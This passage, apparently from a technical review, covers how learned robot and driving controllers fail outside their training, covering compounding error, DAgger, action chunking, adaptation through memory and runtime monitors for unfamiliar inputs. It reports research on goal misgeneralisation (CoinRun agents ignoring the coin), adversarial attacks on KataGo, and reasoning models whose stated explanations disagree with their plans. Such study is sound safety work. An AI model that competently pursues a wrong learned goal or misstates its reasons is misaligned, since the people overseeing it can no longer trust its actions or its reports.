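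Among these seven, the newer models show no clear improvement over the older ones. The oldest design kept about as much of its success as the best of the 2026 models. Models have improved since the first VLAs, though. In the LIBERO-Plus tests, changed lighting cut the original OpenVLA's success rate from 76.5% to 4.4%, but OpenVLA-OFT's only from 97.1% to 85.8%. Guo and colleagues also report 94.8% for OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on one LIBERO-Plus task that was especially hard for π0.5. Scores from different benchmarks are only roughly comparable; for example, UniVLA's normal success rate was 95% in LIBERO-Plus and 79% in LIBERO-MOR.

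Models with similar normal scores depended on different inputs. TBD-VLA scored 95.5% and π0.5 scored 97% under normal conditions, but when the arm's readings of its own position were completely missing, TBD-VLA succeeded in 0.5% of trials and π0.5 in 70.5%.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

When a bottle has been moved, a gripper may flail about, or it may close smoothly on the place where the bottle used to be. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies the difference between these kinds of failure in agents (controllers trained by reinforcement learning). In a capability failure, the agent does nothing useful in the new situation, whereas in goal misgeneralisation it keeps its skills but acts as if it had learned a different reward.

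Their formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that the agent produces:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R)·η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d)·η(d)

p_agt(τ) is the probability of τ if the agent is pursuing some goal R, and p_dev(τ) is its probability under fixed policies d that pursue no particular goal. The weights η are the prior plausibility of each goal or policy. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment but p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck had about 7%. The sums are too large to compute in richer environments, so in the other experiments Langosco and colleagues judged whether the agent was goal-directed from its behaviour.

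In the video game CoinRun, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters placed it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. To find out what it had learned, they made the end wall passable. The agent ran through it in all 114 trials where it reached the wall, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall". Another part of the agent, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

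In a second experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it was then given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not determined whether the goal was the colour or the shape.

The CoinRun agent missed the coin much less often when just 2% of its training levels had the coin in a random place. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) aims to make training less dependent on such proportions. If unusual levels are rare enough, an agent that always runs right loses almost nothing on average. Minimax regret instead scores an agent by the level where it falls furthest short of the best possible result. In grid worlds, agents trained with methods based on this idea were less prone to goal misgeneralisation than agents trained on random levels in the ordinary way, though the methods did not always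 find the ideal policy.

A behaviour-cloned robot has no reward, so the formal definition does not apply to it directly, but reaching for an object's usual place looks much like running to the coin's usual place. The distinction between capability failures and wrong goals matters because greater skill does not fix both. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world. A better model should reduce capability failures, but if the agent has learned the wrong goal, a better model will also help it pursue that goal more effectively.

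The Go program KataGo has weaknesses despite its superhuman skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to exploit them. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not otherwise play Go well. Its best-known method was to let KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surround and capture the ring before KataGo responded to the danger. Such rings were probably rare in the self-play games KataGo learned from. Human experts could use the same method without a computer's help.

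Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: extra training on hand-made positions, repeated training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring.

### Are the tests harsher than real use?

Opponents searching for a controller's weaknesses are rare on roads and in kitchens, and some benchmark settings are also extreme. *CausalVAD* (2026) tests a driving model with its speed reading set to zero or to 100 m/s (360 km/h). The paper acknowledges that this is rare in normal driving but justifies it as a test of whether the model checks its speed reading against the camera images. The strongest settings in LIBERO-MOR hide 40% of the camera image or delay every command by five steps. A robot that fails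 under those conditions might still work well in a factory. LIBERO-MOR's averages also give every perturbation equal weight, so they do not predict success at any particular site.

In LIBERO-MOR, π0.5's success rate fell from 97% to between 60.5% and 76% under each of the 22 mildest settings, including slight image compression and a 10% change in lighting. At first sight, this suggests that harshness is not the whole explanation for failures. But larger changes often did no further harm. The success rate was about 74% at all three lighting levels, and it rose from 75.5% with one extra object on the table to 93% with five. Something common to the perturbed trials may therefore have lowered π0.5's success rate by about 20 points, whatever the perturbation. Chen, Li and colleagues do not explain the pattern.

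Some of the losses are too large for that explanation. UniVLA succeeded in roughly half its trials under most mild changes, but in only 4% with slight motion blur. Adding one distracting clause to the instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 0.5%, while no other mild change cut it below 41%. The model can often succeed without the instruction, but this result suggests that it doesn't ignore language entirely. Turning the camera by up to 10 degrees and shifting it by up to 3 cm, as a knock might, cut π0.5's success rate to 46%.

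The inertia problem can occur at an ordinary red light, without any perturbation. The number of times a fleet encounters a rare condition also depends on how far it drives. An event that happens once in a million miles would have happened about 200 times in Waymo's first 200 million miles.

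## How do small errors grow once the controller must live with its own actions?

A behaviour-cloned controller learns from situations that an expert's actions produced. When engineers test it on held-out recordings, each new frame follows from what the expert did, however bad the network's previous answer was. On the road, the next frame follows from the network's own action. A small mistake moves the car slightly off the expert's path, where the network has less data, so the next mistake may be larger. Roboticists call this growth compounding error. *Diffusion-2BC* (Machado and Antonelo, 2026) still lists it as one of two important limitations of behaviour cloning for driving.

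### One centimetre per step

Suppose the toy lane-keeper's command is always 1 cm too far to the right, and each step also multiplies the existing offset by some factor a:

x_{t+1} = a·x_t + 1 cm

Correct steering removes a tenth of the offset at each step, so a = 0.9. The offset then approaches 10 cm, where the correction cancels the error, and never exceeds it. If a = 1.1, the car leaves the 0.5 m band covered by its training after 19 steps, or just under two seconds. If the same rule still holds outside the band, the car is 11.6 m from the centre after 50 steps.

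| Steps | Offset with a = 0.9 | Offset with a = 1 | Offset with a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 cm | 10 cm | 15.9 cm |
| 19 | 8.6 cm | 19 cm | 51.2 cm |
| 50 | 9.9 cm | 50 cm | 1,164 cm |

A network produces a = 1.1 if it has learned the slope of the steering rule with the wrong sign, so that it steers outward by a tenth of the offset. This mistake may barely show in the recordings. If the expert almost always kept within 1 cm of the centre, the correct commands there are at most 1 mm, and the network's commands differ from them by at most 2 mm because of the wrong sign. This difference is small compared with the 1 cm error that both networks make, so their test scores could be nearly the same even though one car stays in its lane and the other leaves the road.

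### Growth with the square of time

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classic result on compounding error. Let ε be the probability that the network picks a different action from the expert in a situation that the expert reached. Let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If J is the expected total cost, π the network and π* the expert, then

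J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

One factor of T arises because the network can make its first mistake at any of the T steps, with probability at most ε at each. The other arises because that mistake may lead to situations the expert never visited, where the bound ε no longer applies, and in the worst case the network incurs a loss of 1 at every remaining step.

Suppose a network makes ten decisions a second, or 600 a minute, with an error rate of 1 in 10,000. On recordings, it would make an average of 0.06 mistakes a minute. In closed loop, the bound allows the equivalent of 600² × 0.0001 = 36 extra completely bad steps in that minute. Over two minutes, the average for recordings doubles to 0.12, but the bound quadruples to 144.

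Quadratic growth is the worst case, and many systems do much better. But tightening the bound requires further assumptions, because errors do grow quadratically in some problems (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*).

### DAgger

The same paper introduced DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which collects the expert's answers in situations that the learner itself reaches:

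1. Train a network on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the network drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations, and add the answers to the data.
4. Retrain on all the data so far, and repeat from step 2.

After enough rounds, the training data resemble the situations the network will meet in use. If its error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the one-minute example, if u is 5, the limit falls from 36 to 5 × 600 × 0.0001 = 0.3. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, as when a car goes over a cliff, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

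Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A linear controller steered five times a second from an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Training on more laps by the human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were much alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of about a lap each, and never after 15. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which gradually hands control from the expert to the learner, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

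In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned controller therefore had no examples of standing right against one, and often got stuck there. Controllers trained with DAgger got stuck in early rounds too, but then learned how to get out from the expert's answers.

A frozen controller cannot use DAgger because DAgger changes the weights, so all the rounds of training have to take place before release. After release, the controller will still reach situations caused by its own actions. Even if a remote human supplied the right action in time, the network would make the same mistake the next time. Waymo's retraining between releases is similar to DAgger.

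### When the actions come from a short list

More recent theory is kinder to behaviour cloning, at least for discrete actions such as button presses or words. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed networks trained with the log loss, which penalises a network according to how little probability it gave the expert's action. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's shortfall in reward satisfies

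J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n

Here J is expected total reward rather than cost, R is the largest possible total reward, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses between. The number of steps does not appear in the formula. If the reward is a single point for finishing the task, longer tasks are no harder to imitate. If every step can earn a point, R equals the number of steps, so the shortfall grows linearly with the number of steps rather than quadratically.

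The proof counts errors by whole run instead of by step. The learner and the expert face the same situations until they first disagree, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is acting. If they disagree in one run out of 100, the learner can lose at most 1% of the maximum reward, however long the run is. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result, because they took the error rate per step as given, while Foster and colleagues asked how low training can make the error rate over a whole run.

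Their bound requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, a network able to represent the expert's policy exactly, and the same weights at every step. They also proved that under these conditions no method can improve on this rate in general, even if it can query the expert as DAgger does. The kart controller probably did not meet the second condition, since a linear function of a tiny image is unlikely to reproduce a human's steering. That may be why DAgger helped it so much.

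### When the actions are continuous

Steering angles and motor commands are continuous, so a network almost never matches the expert's action exactly. If the right command is 3 cm and the network outputs 3.0001 cm, that counts as a disagreement. The disagreement rate is therefore close to 100% even for an excellent network, which makes both of the earlier bounds useless. Rounding commands to a grid would allow exact matches, but the rounding errors can also compound.

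Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially even in systems that look easy to control. Their assumptions favour the learner:

- The dynamics are deterministic and smooth, though the learner does not know them.
- The expert is deterministic and smooth.
- The system is stable, both by itself and with the expert in control. If two runs differ in their starting state or in one command, the effect of that difference shrinks exponentially from step to step.

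They constructed a family of such problems in which n demonstrations are enough to learn the expert's actions with an error of about ε_n in the expert's own situations. Yet for every learner of a certain kind, at least one problem in the family leads to an error in closed loop of at least

C·min{1.05^H·ε_n, 1/(ML²)}

where H is the number of steps, C is a constant, and L and M limit how steep and how sharply curved the learned policy can be. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. The second term caps the growth, because the costs in the problem are themselves limited.

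The bound covers every method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations and returns a "simple" policy, meaning a smooth function of the current state, with no memory, whose random noise (if any) is the same in every state. This includes behaviour cloning, offline reinforcement learning and methods that try to infer the expert's goals, even if the learner knows the cost function. If the system may be unstable without the expert's control, the factor rises to 2^H, up to a cap, and the bound applies to every learner and every kind of policy, provided that the system has enough state variables.

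### Why one policy cannot suit both systems

Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a one-dimensional system whose dynamics contain an unknown sign. With a strength of 1.2, it is

x_{t+1} = ±1.2·x_t + u_t

The expert keeps x at zero, so the demonstrations look the same for either sign. The learner starts slightly off zero because of an earlier error. Close to zero, a smooth policy is roughly u = k·x, so each step multiplies x by k + 1.2 or k − 1.2, depending on the sign. These factors are 2.4 apart, so for any k, at least one has a magnitude of 1.2 or more, and the error in that system grows by at least 20% a step.

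Exponential growth may not seem surprising here, because this small system is unstable if left alone. But the construction behind the main theorem creates the same dilemma in two dimensions, with two candidate systems that would both settle down without any commands. Doing nothing would therefore be safe, but it would not copy the expert along the one direction that the demonstrations cover. Copying the expert there cancels the coupling that kept the other direction stable.

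Longer demonstrations don't help, and the bounds hold even if each one is infinitely long. Once the expert has brought the system to rest, every further step shows it at rest and reveals nothing about which way the learner's own errors will push it. For the same reason, another hour of perfectly centred driving would not show the lane-keeper what to do when it is 20 cm off centre.

In the one-dimensional example, policies that are not simple can avoid this error growth. A policy that alternates between u = −1.2x and u = +1.2x reaches zero within two steps, whichever sign is correct. A policy with memory can infer the sign from the system's response to its first command, then cancel the error. Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on their hard stable system. With ordinary behaviour cloning, closed-loop error rose during training while error on held-out demonstrations fell. Diffusion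 policies, whose randomness can vary with the state, did better.

The theorem proves that such systems exist, but not that they are common. When Foster and colleagues cloned an expert controller for a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, the loss of reward did not grow with the length of the walk once they put the rewards on a common scale.

### Committing to several actions at once

In action chunking, the network observes the state once, outputs a short sequence of actions, and carries out all or part of it before observing again. This was already common in robotics when Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that it can keep errors from growing exponentially. With long enough chunks, the closed-loop error is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations,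 however long the task.

The proof requires a system that is stable without feedback. As a rough example, suppose each observation leads the network to make a faulty correction that doubles the existing error, while the system left alone shrinks any error by a tenth per step. If the network observes at every step, the error grows. If it instead leaves the system alone for seven steps after a correction, the error shrinks to 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 of its size, which more than cancels the doubling. A correction that quadrupled the error would need 14 steps, so the number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which the correction multiplies the error. The proof also assumes that the planned actions would keep some simulated version of the system stable, though this version need not match the real one.

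The theorem applies only if the robot carries out the chunk of actions it predicts, rather than using just the first action before observing again. In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, Zhang and colleagues found that success rose sharply when the robot carried out slightly longer chunks. Their networks output target positions for the gripper, and a fast low-level controller moved the arm towards them. This setup tends to make the system stable. Chunking was disastrous on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without that stability.

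The toy lane-keeper does not meet the condition either, because without steering its offset stays the same instead of shrinking. There is also a practical drawback, because a car at 100 km/h that carried out seven steps of a tenth of a second each would travel about 19 m before it used a new observation.

Later work disputes how much stability explains. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, injected small action errors into twelve robot manipulation tasks and measured whether they grew or shrank. The error clearly shrank in few states, and growth was common wherever the trend was clear, both when the robot completed its chunk and when it replanned. This doesn't contradict the theorem, but it suggests that many real tasks don't meet its condition. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) offers another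 explanation. Earlier observations have less accumulated error, so they are closer to the training data, and the network may predict the expert's action better from them than from the latest one.

### Adding noise while the expert drives

For systems that are unstable without control, Zhang and colleagues collect data by adding random noise to the expert's commands before the machine carries them out, while recording the commands the expert intended. The noise pushes the machine off course, so the recordings show how the expert brings it back. In the lane-keeper, a push of 10 cm to the right would expose a slope with the wrong sign, because the expert would steer 1 cm left and the faulty network 1 cm right.

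They proved that if half the demonstrations have added noise and half do not, the closed-loop error grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. The system may be unstable by itself, but the expert must be able to stabilise it. The dynamics, the expert and the learned policy must all be smooth, and their smoothness limits how strong the noise can be. The harsher bound of Simchowitz and colleagues does not apply, because it assumes demonstrations without added noise.

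On HalfCheetah, training on the noisy commands instead of the intended ones was catastrophic at high noise levels. In theory, the learner also needs clean runs because noise shifts the average path, so a learner that saw only noisy runs could miss what the expert does on the normal path. In the experiments, the share of clean runs made little difference once there were enough noisy runs.

With this recipe, noise injection performed about as well as DAgger on HalfCheetah, even though the expert provided all the data in one session before any network was trained. That suits a controller whose weights will be frozen. But the expert demonstrates recovery only near its usual path. If the pushes during data collection never move the car more than 10 cm, a gust that moves it 2 m still puts it where the network has no data.

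## Can a controller with fixed weights adapt, and do larger models remove the problem?

A controller with fixed weights can adapt if it has a memory, so the same weights can steer differently on dry tarmac and on ice. Walking robots have adapted this way to oil, heavy loads and locked joints. Larger models also help in some rare situations, but they still fail, and making a model larger does not let it detect a condition that the sensors don't pick up.

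### Inferring a hidden condition

Suppose the toy lane-keeper's tyres can lose grip, so that each command moves the car only a fraction g of the intended distance. The camera does not show g, but a controller that remembers one step can calculate it from its last command and the movement that followed:

g = (x_t − x_{t−1}) / u_{t−1}

u_t = −0.1·x_t / g

On a dry road, g is 1 and the second line is the usual steering rule. Suppose the car is now 30 cm to the right on ice, where g is 0.5. The controller still assumes a dry road and commands 3 cm to the left, but the car moves only 1.5 cm. At 28.5 cm, the usual command would be 2.85 cm. The controller divides this by 0.5 and commands 5.7 cm, which moves the car the correct 2.85 cm on ice. It has adapted by changing its remembered numbers while using the same formulas.

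With this method, the controller cannot detect ice until it has to steer, because a centred car with a command of zero stays put whatever the grip. It also cannot tell from one step whether the car has lost grip or a gust has pushed it 1.5 cm to the right. It can tell them apart over several steps, because a steady wind moves the car by the same amount whatever the command, while the effect of lost grip grows with the command.

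### Rapid motor adaptation

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, used the same idea on a four-legged robot that weighs 12 kg and has no camera. It senses only its joints, its tilt and which feet touch the ground. They trained it in simulation and then froze it:

1. The simulator describes the hidden conditions in 17 numbers, including friction, load and motor strength. An encoder network compresses them to eight. A base policy receives the eight numbers, the robot's state and its last action, and outputs target angles for the 12 joints. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together.
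2. A second network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of states and actions. The simulator supplies the right answers.
3. On the real robot, the module updates its estimate 10 times a second, and the base policy uses the latest estimate to issue 100 commands a second.

In the second step, the simulated robot walks using the module's own early, poor estimates, an approach borrowed from DAgger, so the training data include stumbles.

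In simulation, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of trials, compared with 52.1% without the adaptation module and 76.2% when it received the true eight numbers. Half a second of history gave about nine-tenths of the benefit of knowing the conditions. A policy trained for the whole range of conditions without estimating them reached 62.4%. Estimating the 17 physical quantities themselves, instead of the eight numbers, gave 56.5%. Different physical causes can have the same effect on walking, and the eight numbers only need to lead to the right action.

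The real robot crossed an oily plastic sheet, with plastic on its feet, in 90% of runs. In one plotted run, two of the eight numbers shifted when the feet began to slip and stayed shifted while the surface was slippery. The robot also carried 12 kg, twice the heaviest load in training, though Kumar and colleagues ran only about five trials per condition. The simulated tests went only slightly beyond the training ranges, with loads up to 7 kg instead of 6 kg.

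### Longer memories

A controller needs more than half a second of history to adapt to an unfamiliar body. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained one network on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with legs or wheels. The network's memory can reach back about 18 seconds and carries over to the next attempt after a fall. In simulation, it covered an average of 96% of the distance to the goal on ten real robot designs absent from training, compared with 99% for policies trained separately on each robot. A network that was given the robot's dimensions but had a memory of only 64 steps covered 78%.

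Researchers locked one knee of a physical robot in mid-walk. The robot tipped forward, then after two or three seconds walked on three legs, although training had included no three-legged robots. Another robot, walking on two legs without ankle motors, fell at first and walked steadily on its third attempt. These are demonstrations without success rates, and a car on a public road cannot safely fail twice before adapting.

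The review *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) distinguishes three ways a controller can store recent experience: in a short summary vector, as in RMA; as raw history, as in LocoFormer; or in temporary weights. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) describes a variant of the first method that freezes every network weight and adjusts only the summary vector until it correctly predicts the results of past actions.

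*RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026) uses a controller containing small networks whose weights, called fast weights, are updated at every step to store what the robot has just observed. The fast weights reset before each new task, and the main weights stay frozen. The average score on three assembly tasks was 43.9% when pretraining used sequences of 1,000 steps and 71.5% when it used sequences of 8,000 steps, which last over four minutes.

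Giving a controller a little history can make it perform worse than giving it none. On one of these tasks, building a toy car, the base model scored 57% from the current camera frame alone but 39.5% when it also received one past frame. Jiang and colleagues blame misleading correlations, the same problem that makes driving networks copy their previous action. When a person removed a part the robot had already fitted, the one-frame model replaced it in 21 of 40 trials, the two-frame model in 8 and RoboTTT in 33. All three models had trained on half an hour of such removals, so the situation was not new to them.

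Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoboAda* that methods like RMA handle only the kinds of variation that training covered. Their method leaves the large model frozen and fits a small formula while the robot works, much like estimating g. For each direction of movement, it compares three explanations: the robot is unchanged, it scales or shifts every command, or its response depends on its state, such as whether it is holding something heavy. An explanation gets more weight only if it predicts measurements it has not yet been fitted to. In simulations with five frozen models and 11 hidden physical changes, the method raised the average success rate from 27.8% to 62.9%. On one model, it reached 69.6%, compared with 44.8% for their own version of RMA. However, the method corrects only how the robot carries out a plan, so it cannot help when the model chooses the wrong object.

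### Why the best fixed policy tests its guesses

Memory can be useful even when the sensors show everything. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can read a map that gives their exact location, or peek into each enclosure, which works 95% of the time. With only a few training zoos, the robot can learn to read all of their maps perfectly, so training favours the map. If it then misreads one new map in five, peeking would have been better. The otters' location is in effect hidden, because a robot with so little training cannot reliably read it from a new map.

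They express this as a formula for the reward to expect after training:

J(π) = E_{M ~ P(M|D)} [J_M(π)]

Here D is the training data, M is one possible version of the world, and P(M|D) is how probable that version is given the data. J_M(π) is the total reward that policy π would earn in M. The controller acts in one of these worlds without knowing which. Decision theorists call a problem with a hidden state a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), and Ghosh and colleagues call this one an epistemic POMDP because the hidden part comes from a lack of data. The result of each action is evidence about which world is real, so the best policy usually needs memory.

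Their small test case is a guessing game with pictures of clothes. The player guesses labels until one is right and loses a point for each wrong guess. Suppose that, for a new picture, the correct probabilities given the training data are 60% for shirt, 30% for coat and 10% for dress, and the game stops after 20 guesses.

| Policy | Expected points lost |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |
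| Guess at random each time, with the best fixed odds | about 1.7 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat", then "dress" | 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 |

The random player does best when it picks each answer with a chance proportional to the square root of that answer's probability, or about 47%, 33% and 19%. Standard reinforcement learning produces the first policy because the first guess is always right on the training pictures, so training never rewards changing the guess after a mistake.

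The best policy may even take an action that would be a mistake in every possible situation if the controller knew which one it was in. A driver who suspects ice might tap the brakes early to test the road. The tap would be pointless if the driver knew the road was dry, and a driver who knew it was icy would just slow down. It is worthwhile only because the driver doesn't know whether the road is icy. In the one-dimensional system with an unknown sign, the first command can likewise serve as a test of the sign.

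In the guessing game, a wrong guess loses one point and the player finds out at once. But if a car's controller wrongly predicts that a lorry will give way, the car may crash, so testing a guess is only useful when a mistake would have minor consequences. The formula also requires the right probabilities, which nobody can calculate for a real road. Ghosh and colleagues therefore tested an approximation that trains four policies on overlapping sets of video-game levels and penalises disagreement between them. It scored higher on new levels than a standard algorithm in three of four games and about the same in the fourth.

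The training of RMA and LocoFormer resembles the formula, with each simulated robot as one possible world. But engineers choose the range of robots by hand, and real conditions may lie outside that range.

### What larger models add

Many developers of driving systems hope that models pretrained on a wide range of images and text will cope better with rare events. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation of what it should do and why, and then outputs a path for about the next six seconds. In NVIDIA's tests, it planned up to 12% more accurately on challenging cases than a version that outputs only the path. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had close encounters 25% less often than that version. Results also improved steadily as the model grew from 0.5 billion to 7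 billion parameters.

These reductions are relative. If the simpler version left the road in 20 of 1,000 runs, the reasoning version would do so in 13. NVIDIA also says that the model demonstrates "a practical path towards Level 4", meaning driving in a defined set of conditions without a human ready to take over, but this is the developer's opinion. NVIDIA reports from its road tests that the model responds in 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels almost 3 m, and that it drove successfully in a city.

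The written explanations are not always reliable. *Alpamayo-R1* warns that a model trained only to imitate them can name causes that are not in the scene, or describe one action and plan another. NVIDIA added a reward for explanations that match the planned action, which improved consistency by 37%.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* also cites Poutine, another reasoning model, which won Waymo's 2025 challenge for driving from camera images, as evidence that such models excel in rare situations. But the win only shows that Poutine did better than the other entrants, and it may still fail often.

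A much smaller model has since scored higher than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the AlpaSim simulator, even though NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours of driving. The model, described in KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), has 68 million parameters, about a hundredth of Alpamayo's 7 billion, and was trained in less than a day on one machine with eight processors. KE:SAI designed the training to prevent known shortcuts, including copying the previous action, and this design may matter more than the model's size.

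A large model also has to run on the car's own computer. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) addresses this constraint. The same limits keep Waymo's vision-language model out of real-time control. That model provides hints about rare scenes, but Waymo still issued a recall over hand signals in November 2026.

Hidden physical changes are a clearer limit. A full mug can look the same as an empty one to any model, and the robot has to lift it to find out which it is. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested frozen models under such changes. The 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 26.8% of trials and the 2-billion-parameter Cosmos Policy in 25.1%. The two differ in design as well as size, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of size.

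### Learning from corrections after release

The alternative is to let part of the controller keep learning. Guo and colleagues' small correcting network learns from an operator's takeovers while the robot continues to work. Its loss penalizes large corrections, so it leaves the frozen model's actions mostly unchanged in situations where nobody has intervened.

The test was to insert three types of plug into sockets, with ten trials for each type. The frozen model succeeded in 10% of trials. After two hours of human work, the version with corrections succeeded in 53.3%. Adding the same two hours of takeovers to the training set and retraining the whole model gave only 20%. Each method had only thirty trials, but the difference between 16 successes with corrections and 3 with the frozen model is large.

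Guo and colleagues also corrected GPT-6 Astra, whose weights they could not change. They added a description of each takeover to its next prompt, and after two or three takeovers a given type of failure had often largely stopped. In simulation, its success rate at attaching a camera to a tripod rose from 0% to 50%. The model again adapted through context, but it is too slow for work that needs continuous fine corrections.

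Online learning can also make a good controller worse. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tried six methods that update part of the system by gradient descent during use. On an unchanged robot, where the frozen model succeeded in 95% of trials, five of the six methods did worse, and the lowest success rate was 47.5%. The system of Guo and colleagues has another risk. It treats any action the operator lets pass as acceptable, so a tired operator who misses a mistake would reinforce it.

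A controller that keeps learning after deployment is hard to approve. If a fleet drives n miles without a certain failure, a regulator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n per mile. Showing a rate below one in a million miles therefore takes about three million miles without a failure, all driven by the same controller. If the weights changed every night, each version would have only a day to complete the test. If each car learned separately, the regulator would have to assess thousands of different controllers.

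Limiting the size of the corrections would help, because engineers could test the frozen controller with the worst corrections allowed. Controllers that adapt through memory are easier to approve, because their weights stay the same and engineers can replay a recorded trip. They are still harder to approve than controllers without memory, because the tests have to cover different histories as well as different situations.

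### Can a fixed controller be general?

Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022), in *The Holon System*, argue that a trained network with fixed weights cannot have general intelligence because it only multiplies its inputs by numbers that never change, however many unfamiliar inputs it receives. They measure generality by "Work on Command", the ability to respond at any time to a new task, new limits or new surroundings while using what the system already knows. Their example is a factory machine that is ordered to stop assembling one product and immediately start on another, with some new tools and a list of defects to avoid. They propose a system that keeps revising its own model of the world, but give no experimental results for it in the paper.

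The results on memory count against part of this argument. A network with fixed weights can implement a learning procedure, and change its behaviour a great deal, when its input includes its recent history. In RoboTTT, which comes close to the factory example, a robot watched one video of a person assembling a circuit in an arrangement absent from the robot's training, then built the same circuit in six of ten trials. Steunebrink and colleagues also define generality as a matter of degree, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a fixed network has none.

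They are right, though, that these controllers don't retain what they learn. A robot with LocoFormer's memory can learn to walk on three legs, but it loses that experience within about 18 seconds, and RoboTTT's fast weights return to their starting values before the next task. A robotaxi with either kind of memory might adapt to an icy road during a trip, but it would have to adapt again the next morning.

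## Can the system detect that a situation is outside its training?

The system can detect to some extent that a situation is outside its training. In one test on real traffic, most detectors could barely tell new cities and weather from familiar ones, and the best ranked a new scene as stranger than a familiar one about 71% of the time. Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms, because new situations are rare on the road.

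A detector for situations outside the training is a kind of runtime monitor, a component that checks the controller's inputs or outputs during use and raises an alarm when they look untrustworthy. The detector scores each input, usually giving stranger inputs higher scores, and raises the alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

### What the scores measure

The cheapest score uses the network's own confidence. A classifier outputs a probability p_k for each class k, and the monitor computes

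s = 1 − max_k p_k

which is high when no class stands out. This fails when a network is confident about something unfamiliar, as ReLU classifiers are when the input is far enough from the data. The toy lane-keeper outputs only a steering command, so it has no confidence to check. If a camera-based version reverts to a constant output and steers straight ahead, the command looks perfectly ordinary.

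Other monitors measure distance from the training data. They usually compare features, the numbers that an inner layer of the network computes from the input, because distances between raw images mean little. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance

d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

where z is the feature vector of the new input, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training features. With a single feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the lane-keeper's recorded offsets are spread evenly between −0.5 m and 0.5 m, their standard deviation is 0.29 m, and an offset of 2 m scores 6.9.

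The formula treats the training data as one oval cloud, so it can rate an unfamiliar situation as closer to the training data than a familiar one. In the earlier example, offsets reached 0.5 m at 30 km/h but only 0.1 m at 100 km/h. If half the recordings are at each speed, an unfamiliar offset of 0.4 m at 100 km/h scores 2.2, while a familiar offset of 0.5 m at 30 km/h scores 2.6. Measuring the distance to the nearest recordings avoids this mistake, because the closest recording at 100 km/h differs in offset by 0.3 m. Neither method helps if the network's features don't capture what is new. A network that learned to steer by lane markings may have no feature that responds to a horse on the verge.

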